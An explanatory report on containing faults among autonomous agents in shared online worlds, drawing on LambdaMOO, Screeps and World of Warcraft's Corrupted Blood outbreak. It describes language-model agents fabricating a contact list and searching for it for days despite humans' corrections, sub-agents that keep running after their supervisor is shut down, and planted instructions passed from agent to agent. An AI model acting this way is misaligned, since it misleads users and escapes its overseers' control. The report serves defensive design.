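# Containing and gradually releasing autonomous agents in shared online worlds

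## What a shared online world is and how one agent's fault reaches everyone

A shared online world is a persistent platform whose state many users and programs read and change at the same time. Persistent means that the platform keeps running when a user logs off, so a door left open stays open for the next visitor. State is whatever the platform keeps on record, such as objects, positions, account balances, messages and often the programs themselves. The earliest worlds consisted only of text, and users typed commands to walk between rooms and pick things up. Later ones added graphics, markets and land for sale. An online encyclopedia or a social network also fits the definition, even without a landscape, because people and programs edit the same pages or post to the same feed.

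*From Prompt to Service* (2026), a paper on software for AI-driven virtual worlds, lists intelligent agents among their ordinary features, along with avatars and user-made content. Programs acted in virtual worlds long before language models existed. Users write some of these programs. In LambdaMOO, a text world of the 1990s, almost every command a player types runs a small program, and anyone who seriously wants to extend the world has to write more of them. The platform runs others, such as those that control shopkeepers and monsters. The multiplayer networking company coherence also mentions player characters on "auto pilot" that keep affecting the world while their owners are offline.

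Language-model agents are the newest participants, and outside operators usually run them. A language model by itself only produces text; software around it turns the text into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition, that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model picks an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the software stops it.

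An agent here is any program that chooses and carries out actions in the world without a person approving each one. This includes both a computer-run shopkeeper that follows ten fixed rules and a language model. The operator is the person or company that runs an agent, and the platform is whoever runs the world. A platform can rewrite its own shopkeeper overnight, but it can't repair an agent that someone else operates, although it can slow that agent down or ban it.

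A fault is behaviour that harms the world or its users, whether it comes from a bug, a bad interaction or an attack. A bad interaction can occur even when every agent involved is working as designed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe as a group. The blast radius of a fault is the share of users, agents or state that it can reach before someone stops it. A lamp that flickers in one room has a tiny blast radius, but a lamp that copies itself can reach much further, especially if it is a replicator, meaning that its copies can also copy themselves.

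### Three routes from one agent to everyone else

Programs in the same world usually run on the same machines, so one program can slow down the others without damaging anything. Suppose a player builds a lantern that checks every object in town, many times a second, for something to light. The server is busy with those checks, so everyone in town waits longer for a door to open. In games whose clock advances in time steps, a slow program can hold up the clock for all players if the server has to finish everyone's work before the next step.

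Programs can overload a shared resource even when none of them is badly written. *yduj lore*, an informal text about LambdaMOO, describes a server on which 250 people were often logged in at once, with about 350 queued tasks competing against them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives a similar example in which a team of language-model agents shares a fixed daily pool of credits for an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, the credits run out well before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used very little.

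Faults spread more slowly through shared state, but they last longer. Suppose an agent keeps the price board in a market town. It misreads a column, lists grain at one coin instead of a hundred, and then crashes. Hours later, other trading agents that never interacted with it read the board, sell at that price and enter the sales in their own ledgers. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults among agents, explains that permissions are a poor defence here because each agent may receive its permissions separately, yet all of them read what the others write to a common workspace.

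Something close to this happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system, according to Reid and colleagues' 2026 report. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look up the list, created an empty file named after it, and agents that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Because the agents came from different companies, Reid and colleagues take the episode as a sign that variety among models can weaken such a cascade without preventing it.

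The remaining route is communication, where one agent acts on bad output from another. For example, a scouting agent misreads a map and tells three traders that the bridge is down. One sends its carts the long way round, another buys up flour because it expects a shortage, and the third passes the warning to its partners. Communication overlaps with shared state, since a message on a public board is also a record. The distinction is still useful because a platform can delete a record but can rarely recall a message that someone has already acted on.

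The traders might not check because, as Reid and colleagues say in the 2025 report, a language-model agent typically accepts flawed input as a premise for its own work, where a human colleague might question an odd figure. In their invented example, a forecasting agent reads 10,500 units off a chart as 105,000, and a purchasing agent then places rush orders for the larger number. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the same process, in which local errors spread through the messages agents rely on until the final product is wrong.

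*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by agent systems. The median error passed through five recorded hops between its origin and the first visible symptom, with a range of two to eight. The error usually began as a false belief in the task record, which one agent sent to another, and an action followed. In 85 of the runs, the error spread from one part of the system to at least one other. The agents were working on set tasks rather than in open worlds, and because all of the runs had failed, the numbers don't show how many errors other agents catch along the way.

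Messages can also carry attacks. Reid and colleagues describe planted instructions that cause each agent receiving them to pass them on to the next. A fault can change routes as it spreads. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that agents may forward a compromised result or store it for reuse, so a strong check at one interface does not make the whole system safe.

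### Five kinds of containment

Isolation comes first because a platform has to build it in before anything goes wrong. A sandbox is an environment that lets a program touch only what it has been given. An instance is a separate running copy of a world, or of part of it, with its own state. Complete isolation would block all three routes, but an agent in a sealed copy is of no use to anyone outside it, so platforms leave openings through which faults can spread. Two instances with separate state may still share one overloaded machine. A sandbox around an agent's files doesn't protect the agent from false statements in its input. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agent programs and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted data into the same model context, so text from strangers could be mixed with legitimate instructions.

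Budgets and rate limits are aimed at shared computing. A computing budget caps the processing, memory or queued work that one program or owner may use; a rate limit caps how many actions an account may take in a given time. LambdaMOO does its accounting in operation ticks, a unit of computing work equal to roughly one expression or statement executed. The server counts down as a task runs and aborts the task at zero. (Many games use "tick" for an advance of the clock. That is a time step, and it measures something else.)

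Caps deal well with the lantern. They also slow a replicator, provided they apply to the owner; if each copy gets a new allowance, copying becomes a way around the limit. But caps cannot judge content. The wrong price of grain and the message about the bridge were each a single small action, well within any limit a platform would set. A thousand programs can also exhaust a server together while each stays within its allowance, which is why Reid and colleagues list limits on the number of agents as well as on what each may consume.

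In a staged release, an agent or a code change reaches more of the world in steps, and the platform runs a check before each step. This reduces the blast radius on every route because fewer people are exposed when a fault appears, but the fault has to appear before the release widens. Overload may appear only with the full crowd, and slow corruption of records may take weeks to show. Reid and colleagues recommended in 2025 that testing should increase exposure gradually. In a later report, they start from a sandbox with few agents and a narrow set of actions, but concede that existing tests simplify so heavily that a wide gap remains between what the tests measure and what happens in use. In a world with shared state, a bad record can also reach everyone on the first day if the test group can write to records that everybody reads.

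A platform can stop one agent, one region or the whole world. This prevents new harm by any route, but only if the platform has found everything that needs to stop, which it often has not. An agent may have started other agents, and Reid and colleagues describe how these sub-agents can keep running unseen after someone shuts down their supervisor. They recommend recursive shutdown, which passes the stop signal down to every sub-agent, with a fixed lifespan as a backstop for any that miss it. They also describe circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to notice. A wider stop is more likely to catch the agent at fault, but it also interrupts more users who did nothing wrong.

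None of these four removes what a fault has already written. That takes clean-up, which finds and deletes the bad objects or records, or rollback, which returns code or world state to an earlier saved version. Second Life's *Recent February 1st Outage* describes a bug in new code for a virtual world of user-built objects. The platform responded by returning the affected regions (separately run pieces of the map) to an earlier software version. Rolling back code stops a bug from doing further damage, but it generally doesn't repair records that the new code has spoiled. To fix those, the platform has to edit or replace the world state. Neither clean-up nor rollback recovers lost computing time or undoes what agents did elsewhere in response to a bad message.

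### Why restarting the server is not a cure

Restarting a computer often fixes it because many faults exist only in temporary memory, which a restart clears. A persistent world is designed to avoid losing its state in this way.

LambdaMOO shows the mechanism in its simplest form. The server keeps the working copy of the world in memory and periodically writes it to a file, a save known as a checkpoint. To start the server, the administrator names a database file to load, which holds every object in the world and the programs that drive those objects. So if a player creates a replicator at noon, the server saves at one o'clock and the administrator restarts it at two, the replicator and its code come back with everything else. According to LambdaMOO's *The First Tasks Run By the Server*, the server's start-up clean-up begins with users who were connected when the file was written, for instance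 by moving their characters home. The server treats a harmful object like any other, so removing it takes a specific instruction.

Commercial software follows the same pattern. The *Storage* page of coherence's documentation describes a server that periodically saves the world and reloads the saved objects when it resumes. Another page covers a version without that feature, in which a restart loses the state of the world, so it would clear a bad object along with everything anyone had built. The evidence for Second Life is thinner. In the forum thread *Do region restarts reset scripts?*, Innula Zenovka (2009) asked fellow residents that question, and the answer was "not usually".

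Language-model agents also save state of their own, so an error can persist in an agent as well as in the shared world. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent's context, the text the model is currently working from, to a computer's temporary memory, and its files to permanent storage. Restarting the agent may empty the context, but a false note in the files will still be there when the agent next reads them. After a platform has removed an error from its own records, an agent that kept a copy can therefore write it back in.

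The remaining option is rollback, which requires a copy without the fault. A platform that overwrites its only save every hour has at most an hour to notice the fault. Keeping older copies gives it longer, but restoring an older copy erases more legitimate work. Linden Lab, the company behind Second Life, offers rollbacks of single regions. Its *Region Rollback Guidelines* ask for the precise point in time to return to, since each backup is an exact copy of one moment and one made too recently still contains the fault. Linden Lab's *I need to request a rollback* warns that recent tenants may lose their furniture, that new goods may vanish from shops, and that script changes made after the backup are gone. Requests that aren't urgent can take up to two business days, during which people who don't know about the fault keep building things they may lose. Users can also exploit a rollback to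 duplicate items that are meant to be impossible to copy, which Linden Lab treats as abuse if done deliberately.

### What to ask of each case

The same questions apply to incidents as different as Second Life's self-replicating objects and the outages of SpaceMolt, a game played by AI agents. What had the platform isolated beforehand, and what did the isolated part still share with the rest? What did it cap, and did the cap apply to each program or to each owner? Did the platform learn of the fault from an alarm or from users' complaints? What did it then stop, and had the fault already reached the saved state? How did the fault and its remedy affect bystanders? Complete answers are rare. Reid and colleagues observe that public databases mostly record failures after they have become public, and that organisations seldom publish accounts of the ones they catch internally.

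## Computing budgets for players' programs: LambdaMOO and Screeps

All player-written programs in LambdaMOO run on one server, so an infinite loop could stop the world for everyone. LambdaMOO's manual gives this danger, whether malicious or accidental, as the reason for limiting how long any program may run.

The server handles all work as tasks, each of which is one run of a program. It starts a command task when a player types a command, and a server task when someone connects or disconnects. Programs can also postpone work. A "fork" statement creates a task that begins after a delay, "suspend" pauses the running task and resumes it later, and "read" makes the running task wait until the player has typed a line. Command and server tasks count as foreground work, while forked, suspended and reading tasks count as background work.

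A foreground task starts with 30,000 operation ticks and five seconds, while a background task gets 15,000 operation ticks and three seconds. The server subtracts one operation tick for almost every expression it evaluates (reading a variable or a fixed value uses none), one for each "if", "fork" or "return" statement, and one for each pass through a loop. When the count reaches zero, the server aborts the task. Suppose a player's program checks the lamps in a town and uses 20 operation ticks on each. It can check 1,500 lamps when run as a command, but only 750 when run in the background. Tasks rarely reach the time limit, because they run out of operation ticks first.

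The allowance covers one unbroken stretch of work. A program with 10,000 lamps to check can check 700, suspend itself and resume with a new allowance, as often as it needs to. Each suspension lets the server run someone else's task. If a task uses up its allowance before suspending, LambdaMOO aborts it without undoing the changes it has already made, so a program that was switching lamps off may leave half of them lit.

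The manual chapter *Controlling the Execution of Tasks* explains that administrators can change these numbers from inside the world. The server ignores any allowance below 100 operation ticks or one second, since a mistyped number could otherwise disable every program in the world. It also limits how deeply programs may call one another, to 50 levels by default.

### A program that copies itself

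An allowance for each task doesn't limit the number of tasks. A program could use 100 operation ticks, schedule two copies of itself to run one second later, and end. If each copy does the same, 2^n copies run after n seconds, which makes 1,048,576 after 20 seconds. Each copy uses less than one per cent of its 15,000 operation ticks, but the copies due in that second need about 105 million in total.

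A real server would fall behind this schedule, and the copies would then multiply only as fast as the server could run them. But each copy that ran would leave two more waiting, and waiting tasks take up memory. If each took 200 bytes, a million would fill about 200 megabytes. *yduJ's Theory Of Lag* put the memory of LambdaMOO's whole machine at 256 megabytes, already less than the 330 that the running world needed.

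A server change in June 1991 made copying easier. According to LambdaMOO's *ChangeLog.txt*, version 1.3.0 abolished the "clocks" attached to tasks and let every task, including a forked one, start with a full allowance. To make this reasonable, the server's programmers gave each player a separate queue, expecting that a malicious player who forked many tasks could "only clog his own queue". The same version cut the maximum running time from 60 seconds to 15, still three times the later default for foreground tasks.

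Separate queues share out turns fairly, but only the queued-task limit stops any one queue from growing indefinitely. Whenever a program tries to fork or suspend, the server checks how many tasks the programmer already has waiting. If the number has reached the limit, the server refuses the request and raises an E_QUOTA error.

With a limit of 100, the doubling program would stop growing after about six seconds. At that point 64 copies are due to run, and the first 36 each add a net one task to the queue, bringing it to 100. After that, each copy that starts frees one place, fills it with its first fork, and receives E_QUOTA when it tries the second. The population stays at 100 until somebody kills the remaining copies. LambdaMOO has functions that let owners list and kill their waiting tasks.

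The queue limit applies to the programmer, so spreading the copies over several objects doesn't get around it. But LambdaMOO has no such limit unless somebody sets one, either for an individual or for everyone. Xerox's *tasks.h*, a file of the server's source code, records a December 1998 fix for a bug that in practice allowed one task when the limit was zero, which is enough for a program that keeps starting a single successor. Restarting the server doesn't reliably empty the queue either, because the server saves and restores suspended tasks along with the objects. A limit on tasks also doesn't limit the number of objects, which would be a separate problem with self-replicating objects like those in Second Life.

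### Lag without a culprit

LambdaMOO was slow even when no program was out of control. yduJ blamed the ordinary work of its 250 users and 350 queued tasks. If each user typed one command a second, the server had to run 250 commands a second before it ran any queued tasks.

The scheduler takes the players in turn and runs one task for each. A player with 50 tasks ready to run therefore waits longer for a response to a command, while a player with only one is not supposed to notice any delay. The scheduler also tracks who has recently used a lot of processing and may pass over them, sometimes for several minutes, although yduJ admits not knowing the exact rule. Large numbers of heavy tasks can still slow down everyone, including players who use very little processing.

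yduJ's remedies were mostly good manners. A builder who wants the sky to change colour shouldn't keep a task running to change it, because the program can work out the right colour when somebody looks up. If a room does need a timer, it can start when a visitor enters and stop when the last one leaves. A program that reacts to events should also check whether its previous task is still waiting before it starts another.

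As yduJ reminded builders, they shared the machine with 8,000 other people. If each of them had one task that ran every five minutes, the server would have to run about 27 tasks a second, day and night, even though no player would be near a limit.

### Work that the count misses

Counting operations works well if they all take roughly the same time, but LambdaMOO's built-in functions don't. They are part of the server, and a call to one counts as a single operation tick however much work it involves. In early 2025, a developer of Sindome, a text game that runs on a descendant of LambdaMOO's server, gave players an example in the forum thread *More CPU for the MOO*. Sorting a giant list counts as one tick but may take three seconds. The server runs one task at a time, so nobody else can move or speak until the sort ends. Neither the tick limit nor the five-second limit on foreground tasks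 would stop it.

Sindome's developers mostly avoid such functions and use versions written in the game's own programming language. These can be slower, but they use operation ticks at every step and pause to let other tasks run. The newer server software can also run some functions in a separate thread, which keeps the main one free. The developers use this sparingly because two programs may then change the same data in an unpredictable order.

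The thread is weaker evidence of how often this happens. The three seconds were an illustration, not a measurement. Players reported that the processor reached full load every 15 to 30 minutes, and that doors they had just opened were still closed when they tried to walk through. The developer attributed the load to many complex actions happening at once, such as fights, and ruled out a single runaway program. Another participant suspected a shortage of memory.

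mooR, a modern reimplementation of LambdaMOO's server, doubles the default tick limits but keeps the time limits. *MOO Tasks*, part of its documentation, gives defaults of 60,000 operation ticks and five seconds for foreground tasks, and 30,000 ticks and three seconds for background tasks. The bigger difference is that mooR runs tasks in parallel on several processor cores, so a long sort should occupy one core and leave the others free. Each task runs in a database transaction, and its changes become visible to other tasks only when it finishes or suspends. If those changes conflict with another task's, mooR reruns the whole task. A long program that uses popular objects may therefore take several times its usual processing time, and mooR's documentation recommends splitting such work into smaller tasks.

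### Screeps: a time limit with a reserve

Screeps is an online strategy game for programmers. All players have colonies in one persistent world, and they write JavaScript programs that mine resources, build units and fight. According to the Screeps documentation, the units can react to events without the player's participation, so the scripts run day and night while their owners check on them occasionally.

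Screeps advances in time steps. In each one, the servers run every active player's script and collect the resulting commands, then carry out those commands room by room, according to Screeps' *Server-side architecture overview*. The world can't advance until the last script has ended, so Screeps limits each account's processing time per step. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, the server terminates the script after that time even if it hasn't finished. The ScreepsPlus wiki, a community reference, puts the limit at 20 milliseconds for players without a subscription. Subscribers start with 30 and gain 10 for each level they reach.

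LambdaMOO's unused operation ticks disappear when a task ends, but Screeps lets players save processing time. Screeps' *How does CPU limit work* describes a reserve, which the game calls a bucket, that holds up to 10,000 milliseconds. A script can draw on it to run for longer than its normal limit, up to 500 milliseconds in one time step. Let L be the account's limit, u the time that the script uses in a step, and B the reserve at the start of that step. For limits up to 500, the reserve at the start of the next step is

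**B′ = min(10,000, B + L − u), where u ≤ min(500, L + B).**

In an example from Screeps, an account has a limit of 150 milliseconds per step, and its script normally uses 100. Starting from an empty reserve, the account saves 50 milliseconds per step and has 250 after five steps. In the sixth step, the script can use 150 + 250 = 400 milliseconds, perhaps to plan new routes for all its units. If it uses all 400, the reserve is empty and the limit for the next step is 150 again.

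If the same player saves for 200 steps, the reserve is full. The script can then use 500 milliseconds per step for 28 steps in a row, drawing 350 from the reserve each time. Screeps' page gives a figure of 20 bursts of 500 milliseconds, which is right only if the full 500 comes from the reserve each time. But the same page gives 500 as the limit for a whole step, and the formula uses that limit.

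The reserve lets players choose when to use their processing time without raising the average. Over n steps, a script can use at most n × L plus whatever its owner had saved at the start. The risk is that many players may use their reserves at once. Suppose one processor core runs ten players' scripts in turn. If each script uses 100 milliseconds, the core finishes in one second. If all ten use 500 milliseconds, it takes five seconds, and the rest of the world has to wait. Load that multiplies across players was also a factor in SpaceMolt's outages.

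In Screeps, the computing budget belongs to the account, so players can't get more computing time by copying units. The same script controls all of a player's units in a given part of the world, so each added unit gives it more work to do in the same amount of time.

### Separating one player's code from another's

Because Screeps measures time, all the time a long sort takes counts against the player's limit. For years, however, the server couldn't always stop a script when its time was up. In Screeps' *Clarification request on "Cpu limit abusing"*, a developer explains that the timer sometimes failed to interrupt certain endless loops or heavy built-in functions, such as the one that converts stored text into data. The server then let the script run for 1,000 milliseconds and, if it still hadn't finished, restarted the whole process running it.

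Other players' scripts ran in that process too. Each restart wiped the data they kept in temporary memory, and the server had to set them all up again. To discourage players from causing restarts, Screeps blocked the offending script for several time steps. One player pointed out that ten such scripts on one machine would stretch a time step to over ten seconds. The penalty also affected players who had no obvious reason to expect it. One of them traced most of the resets to a function, supplied by the game, that lists all market orders. The developers couldn't do much to help players find the cause, because the server couldn't tell which line a script was running when it was interrupted.

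Screeps' *Optimizations roadmap* (2017) acknowledged that players' scripts were not fully isolated from one another. They shared memory and garbage collection, the automatic clearing of data that programs no longer need, so time spent clearing one player's data could count against another player's budget. Such a limit still protects the server to some extent, but it is unfair to the player whose budget is reduced, and it makes a script's computing time hard to predict.

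Marcel Laverdet, an outside contributor, wrote software that gives each script a sandbox with its own memory and garbage collection. The game's developers tried it in January 2018 on a public test copy of Screeps. Screeps' *PTR Changelog 2018-01-18* (2018) records that time steps stopped because of an error in the new code, and that the developers were looking for a memory leak after they restarted the server. Later in the same thread, someone running a private copy of the game reported that it kept locking up. Laverdet suspected a bug in the underlying JavaScript engine, which sometimes produced endless loops that nothing could interrupt. A corrected engine ended the lockups, but scripts then began to time out for another reason.

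Screeps' *changelog 2018 03 05* (2018) announced that players on the main servers could choose the new sandbox from March 2018. Their scripts would then run on a separate group of machines, with up to 256 megabytes of memory per player. Exceeding that limit could reset the player's own environment, whereas previously one player's bad script could reset other players' environments. Screeps expected to make the sandbox standard within a few months. A year later, Screeps' *Power Era has begun!* (2019) still listed a separate code limit for the old shared system, 2 megabytes instead of the new system's 5.

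Screeps promised that scripts in these sandboxes would not affect each other "in any way", but this was true of memory at most, because all the scripts still worked on the same world through the same database. By 2017 the database was using the full capacity of the most powerful machine that Screeps' hosting company offered, and adding more servers for scripts no longer helped. A limit on a script's processing time doesn't directly limit how much work its commands create for the database.

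Screeps responded by dividing the world into instances called shards, each with its own database, map and clock. Units can travel between shards through portals. A player's script runs separately in each shard, but the account's computing budget is split between them, so settling in two shards doesn't double it. Players can change the split only once every 12 hours, according to Screeps. Scripts in different shards exchange data through a 100-kilobyte store in each shard, which scripts in other shards can read but not alter. This separation keeps an overload in one shard from spreading to the others, but a script can still pass false information through the stores.

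### Budgets for language-model agents

Companies that host language-model agents have to ration memory as well as processing time, and memory is harder to take back because a paused program keeps what it already holds. While an agent waits for the model's answer, its sandbox may still be full of data from the last command. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts how much memory each action will need and delays the action if there isn't room. The system sorts the host's condition into three states. In green, all sandboxes run and idle ones normally stay in memory. In yellow, the system removes idle sandboxes whose contents it can safely restore and limits how many sandboxes can increase their memory use at the same time. In red, it admits no new actions and lets at most one sandbox with growing memory use run. On a machine with four virtual processors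 and 8 gigabytes of memory, a batch of scientific tasks took 7.9 minutes with the system and 43.4 without it, largely because agents that ran out of memory or time had to start again. The system also completed bursts of work whose combined peak demand was 8.6 times the host's memory. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests themselves, mostly with recorded agent runs, and the system doesn't explicitly account for competition over processors or disk access. It also protects only the host, not the shared world, where an agent can do harm with very little memory, for example by posting a wrong price for grain.

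## Corrupted Blood in World of Warcraft: an effect that left its isolated area

Corrupted Blood was a contagious effect that killed players' characters in the cities of World of Warcraft in September 2005. Blizzard Entertainment, which makes and runs the game, had meant the effect to exist only inside one dungeon but failed to isolate it. A limit on processing time would have done little to stop the spread, because each infection was a routine operation for the game's servers.

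World of Warcraft is an online fantasy game made by Blizzard, which counted more than four million regular players at the time, according to a BBC News report by Mark Ward reposted in *World of Warcraft virtual plague* (lfcrule1972, 2005). Each server runs its own copy of the world, and everyone on a server shares the same cities and countryside. Some dungeons, however, are instances, which means the game creates a fresh copy for more or less every group that enters, as a commenter explained in *World of Warcraft is Infectious* (ringbarer, 2005), a thread on the technology site Slashdot.

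On 13 September 2005, Blizzard released a new dungeon of this kind, Zul'Gurub, for groups of 20 powerful characters, according to Warcraft Wiki's *Patch 1.7.0*. Its final opponent is Hakkar, a winged serpent who infects the group with Corrupted Blood. The effect does 263 to 337 points of damage every two seconds, according to PC Gamer's *The story of World of Warcraft's Corrupted Blood plague*, and spreads to allies standing nearby. The first hit kills a beginner with 250 points of health. A character with 3,000 points could last about 20 seconds, and the effect lasts only several seconds, so a strong character usually survives a single infection.

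Balicer (2007), in *Modeling Infectious Diseases Dissemination Through Online Role-Playing Games*, presumes that Blizzard relied on this short duration, and on the effect's deadliness, to keep it from spreading far. If so, containment depended on the effect's timer. Infected characters could leave the area, but the infection would normally end before anyone could carry it to a city.

### How pets carried it out

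Some characters have animal companions, or pets, that fight beside them. An owner can dismiss a pet, which removes it from the world until the owner summons it again. The epidemiologists Lofgren and Fefferman (2007) explain in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds* that players commonly dismiss a pet in danger because the game penalises owners heavily when a pet dies.

Suppose a hunter's wolf catches Corrupted Blood in the dungeon, and the hunter dismisses the wolf with six seconds of the effect left. The server saves the wolf with the effect still attached and, as Engadget (2007) describes, pauses the effect's timer. An hour later, the hunter summons the wolf outside a city bank. The server restores the wolf with those six seconds remaining and doesn't check whether it is still in the dungeon. The wolf infects its owner and everyone standing nearby, and they infect others.

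Blizzard's engineers later confirmed the main steps in PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague*. Collin Murray said the designers forgot to clear the effect from pets, and John Cash added that no code removed it when a player summoned a pet outside the dungeon. In GamesRadar+'s *There was just a panic*, lead designer Jeff Kaplan joked that they had forgotten to check the flag restricting the effect to Zul'Gurub.

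Accounts differ on whether players also carried the effect out themselves. Lofgren and Fefferman describe victims who teleported to cities before they died or recovered, and Balicer also lists teleporting among the causes. According to Engadget, the effect would have worn off before a teleporting player arrived. The epidemiologists relied on players' accounts, forums and blogs rather than server records, and Lofgren and Fefferman thought pets were the main carriers. Blizzard's eventual fix changed only what pets could catch, which also fits Engadget's version better.

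Geoff Goodman, who designed the fight, told GamesRadar+ that he first considered this a niche bug, since a pet had to catch the effect and its owner had to dismiss and resummon it. But in a popular game, even a rare sequence happens repeatedly. If 500 groups reach Hakkar in a week and one in a hundred makes this mistake, the effect escapes five times.

### Carriers that didn't die

Lofgren and Fefferman think that Corrupted Blood, which killed its victims within seconds, could have burned out quickly. Weak characters would have died and many players would have left the cities or logged off, leaving too few people close together to keep it spreading.

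Computer-controlled characters prevented this. Blizzard makes its shopkeepers and guards very powerful so that players can't disrupt the game by killing them. These characters could therefore carry Corrupted Blood without dying and pass it to anyone who came near. They also stand in places players often visit, so a healthy player arriving to sell armour could catch the effect from the shopkeeper.

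Balicer points out that characters who recovered weren't immune. A guard could infect a shopkeeper, recover, and catch the effect again from a customer. Dead players soon returned to life, some of them revived on the spot by players with healing powers, and could then be infected again. Lofgren and Fefferman estimated that in crowded places each infected character would infect roughly 100 others per hour. They based this on the few public details of the effect, so it is a rough guess at the order of magnitude.

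PC Gamer gives a slightly different account, in which the plague died down in a city once everyone there was dead, then flared up when players came back. Both patterns could have occurred, since a single infected pet could start a new outbreak in a city where the plague had stopped spreading among guards and shopkeepers.

The shopkeepers, guards and pets involved were simple scripted characters that did no planning and spread the effect just by being close to somebody. Any planning came from human players. One of them, Toronorith, admitted to GamesRadar+ that he had helped to spread the plague and had felt smug when the orc capital emptied. The BBC reported that players had started the outbreak deliberately, but according to PC Gamer they began to exploit it only after it was under way. The server applied the same rules whether a pet's owner was careless or malicious, so the effect could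 spread either way.

### Quarantine, restarts and a change to pets

According to PC Gamer, Blizzard noticed the outbreak almost immediately but took days to find the cause. One Slashdot commenter wrote that people on his server had assumed the plague was a planned addition to the game, which would have given them no reason to report it.

The first remedy with a firm date came on 17 September. Another Slashdot commenter quoted a notice in which Blizzard said it would restart its servers in turn from 4 a.m. Pacific time to install several fixes, including one meant to stop Corrupted Blood from existing outside Zul'Gurub. In a later notice, quoted in the same thread, Blizzard admitted that this fix hadn't produced the desired result.

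Blizzard also tried a quarantine, but it is unclear whether this began before or after the first server restarts. Lofgren and Fefferman describe it before the server resets but give no date. A post by ringbarer on 20 September quotes a report that game masters, the Blizzard employees who supervise play, had tried to confine players to certain areas but that the players kept escaping, so the quarantine had begun by then.

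Lofgren and Fefferman give three reasons the quarantine failed: the effect was highly contagious, Blizzard couldn't seal off part of the world, and players probably resisted. Without the ability to seal off an area, Blizzard had a quarantine that was voluntary in practice. Players could walk out or teleport to a distant region, and Balicer considers teleporting enough to make the quarantine futile. Even if 990 of 1,000 players in a city obeyed, the other ten could take the effect elsewhere.

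Quarantine might have failed even if every player had obeyed it. A hunter who had recovered but had an infected wolf in storage would have looked healthy, so a game master separating infected characters from healthy ones would have let the hunter through. The shopkeepers and guards, who could also spread the infection, remained at their posts inside the cities.

Some players organised their own measures. They warned each other to stay in the countryside, which protected those who listened but didn't remove the effect from the cities. One player, Eoin Winters, told GamesRadar+ that others stood on the entrance bridge of Stormwind, a human city, and used a spell to remove the effect from people. This worked for about a day, until players from the enemy faction began killing the healers. Lofgren and Fefferman note that healing also carried a risk, because a patient who was kept alive but not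 cured had longer to infect others.

The outbreak continued after the first restarts. *This makes my head explode* (2005), a blog post reproducing an Ars Technica report by Jeremy Reimer, still described the plague as spreading on 21 September. A day later, the BBC reported that after restarts and quick fixes, the plague was breaking out again in isolated pockets. This probably happened because the server had saved the pets with the effect attached, so the effect survived a restart, as a harmful object does in LambdaMOO.

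Lofgren and Fefferman write that the outbreak stopped when Blizzard reset the affected servers and removed the effect. GamesRadar+ also credits several hard resets, along with a fix for pets. If infected pets survived the resets, the resets alone could not have ended the outbreak.

Cash described two options for cleaning up. Blizzard could search every pet on every server and delete the effect, or it could add code that checked a pet each time its owner summoned it. A search would repair the stored pets, but another pet could catch the effect the next evening. The check would handle both old and new cases, but it would add work to every summons and require code that Cash considered ugly.

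The final change made pets immune to Corrupted Blood. Players could still infect each other during the fight with Hakkar, as the designers had intended, but dismissing a pet no longer preserved the effect. PC Gamer dates the change to nearly a month after the outbreak began. The date usually given is 8 October, while Warcraft Wiki's *Patch 1.8.0* dates the game's next major update to 10 October. Cash and Murray don't explain how Blizzard dealt with infected pets that were already in storage.

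Other accounts of the cure differ from the engineers'. Balicer writes that Blizzard gave players a curative spell, and HEXUS's *The World of Warcraft plague* attributes the end of the outbreak to a change in Hakkar's attack. The engineers' version deserves more weight because they worked on the problem, although they were recalling it many years later. Balicer also dates the start of the outbreak to late September, about two weeks after the update that introduced the effect.

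### Thousands of victims, or millions

Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. The BBC reported that the number of affected characters was thought to be in the thousands. *Epidemic models in online computer games* (2008), a conference abstract, refers to hundreds of infected players. Meyer, however, writes in *20 years ago* that the epidemic killed millions, and PC Gamer reported that it spread to more than four million players.

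That last figure matches the game's total number of players worldwide, but the BBC knew of outbreaks on only a few servers. The first was Archimonde, and at least two others followed. Since each server has its own world, players on the later ones probably repeated the escape with their own pets. The separation between servers seems to have kept an outbreak on one from automatically reaching the rest.

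Deaths are also a poor measure of how many people an outbreak reached, because one character could die several times in an afternoon. Utne Reader's *A User-Friendly Computer Virus* contradicts GamesRadar+'s claim that Blizzard knew at every moment how many players were infected. It reports that when Fefferman asked the company to preserve its data, Blizzard told her it was busy fixing a bug, not logging data for her. Both 2007 papers nevertheless argue that outbreaks in games could help researchers model real epidemics.

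### Checking what crosses the border

An instance isolates its contents only if the platform checks every object that crosses its border or strips the object of state. The difficult part is finding all the crossings. The wolf went into storage inside Zul'Gurub and came out in a city, with its infection inactive in between, so the system that saved and restored pets was also a crossing.

Commenters on Slashdot described an earlier effect that had escaped the same way. An opponent named Baron Geddon cursed characters so that they exploded after a delay. Players dismissed a cursed pet and summoned it again in a crowded trading hall, where the explosion killed many of the characters nearby. Blizzard responded by making pets immune to that curse. If the commenters are right, Blizzard fixed the problem for that curse but still allowed pets to carry Corrupted Blood. The earlier curse did less damage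 because the explosion happened only once, whereas Corrupted Blood kept spreading to new carriers.

A general check would apply to every exit from an instance instead of to a particular effect. The designers would list what may leave, including the treasure players win there. Whenever a pet or a character left, by any means, the server would remove everything not on the list, including temporary effects. If the designers forgot to list a harmless bonus, a few players would lose it. Under Blizzard's arrangement, the designers had to remember to restrict each harmful effect, and one omission let Corrupted Blood into the cities.

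## Self-replicating objects in Second Life

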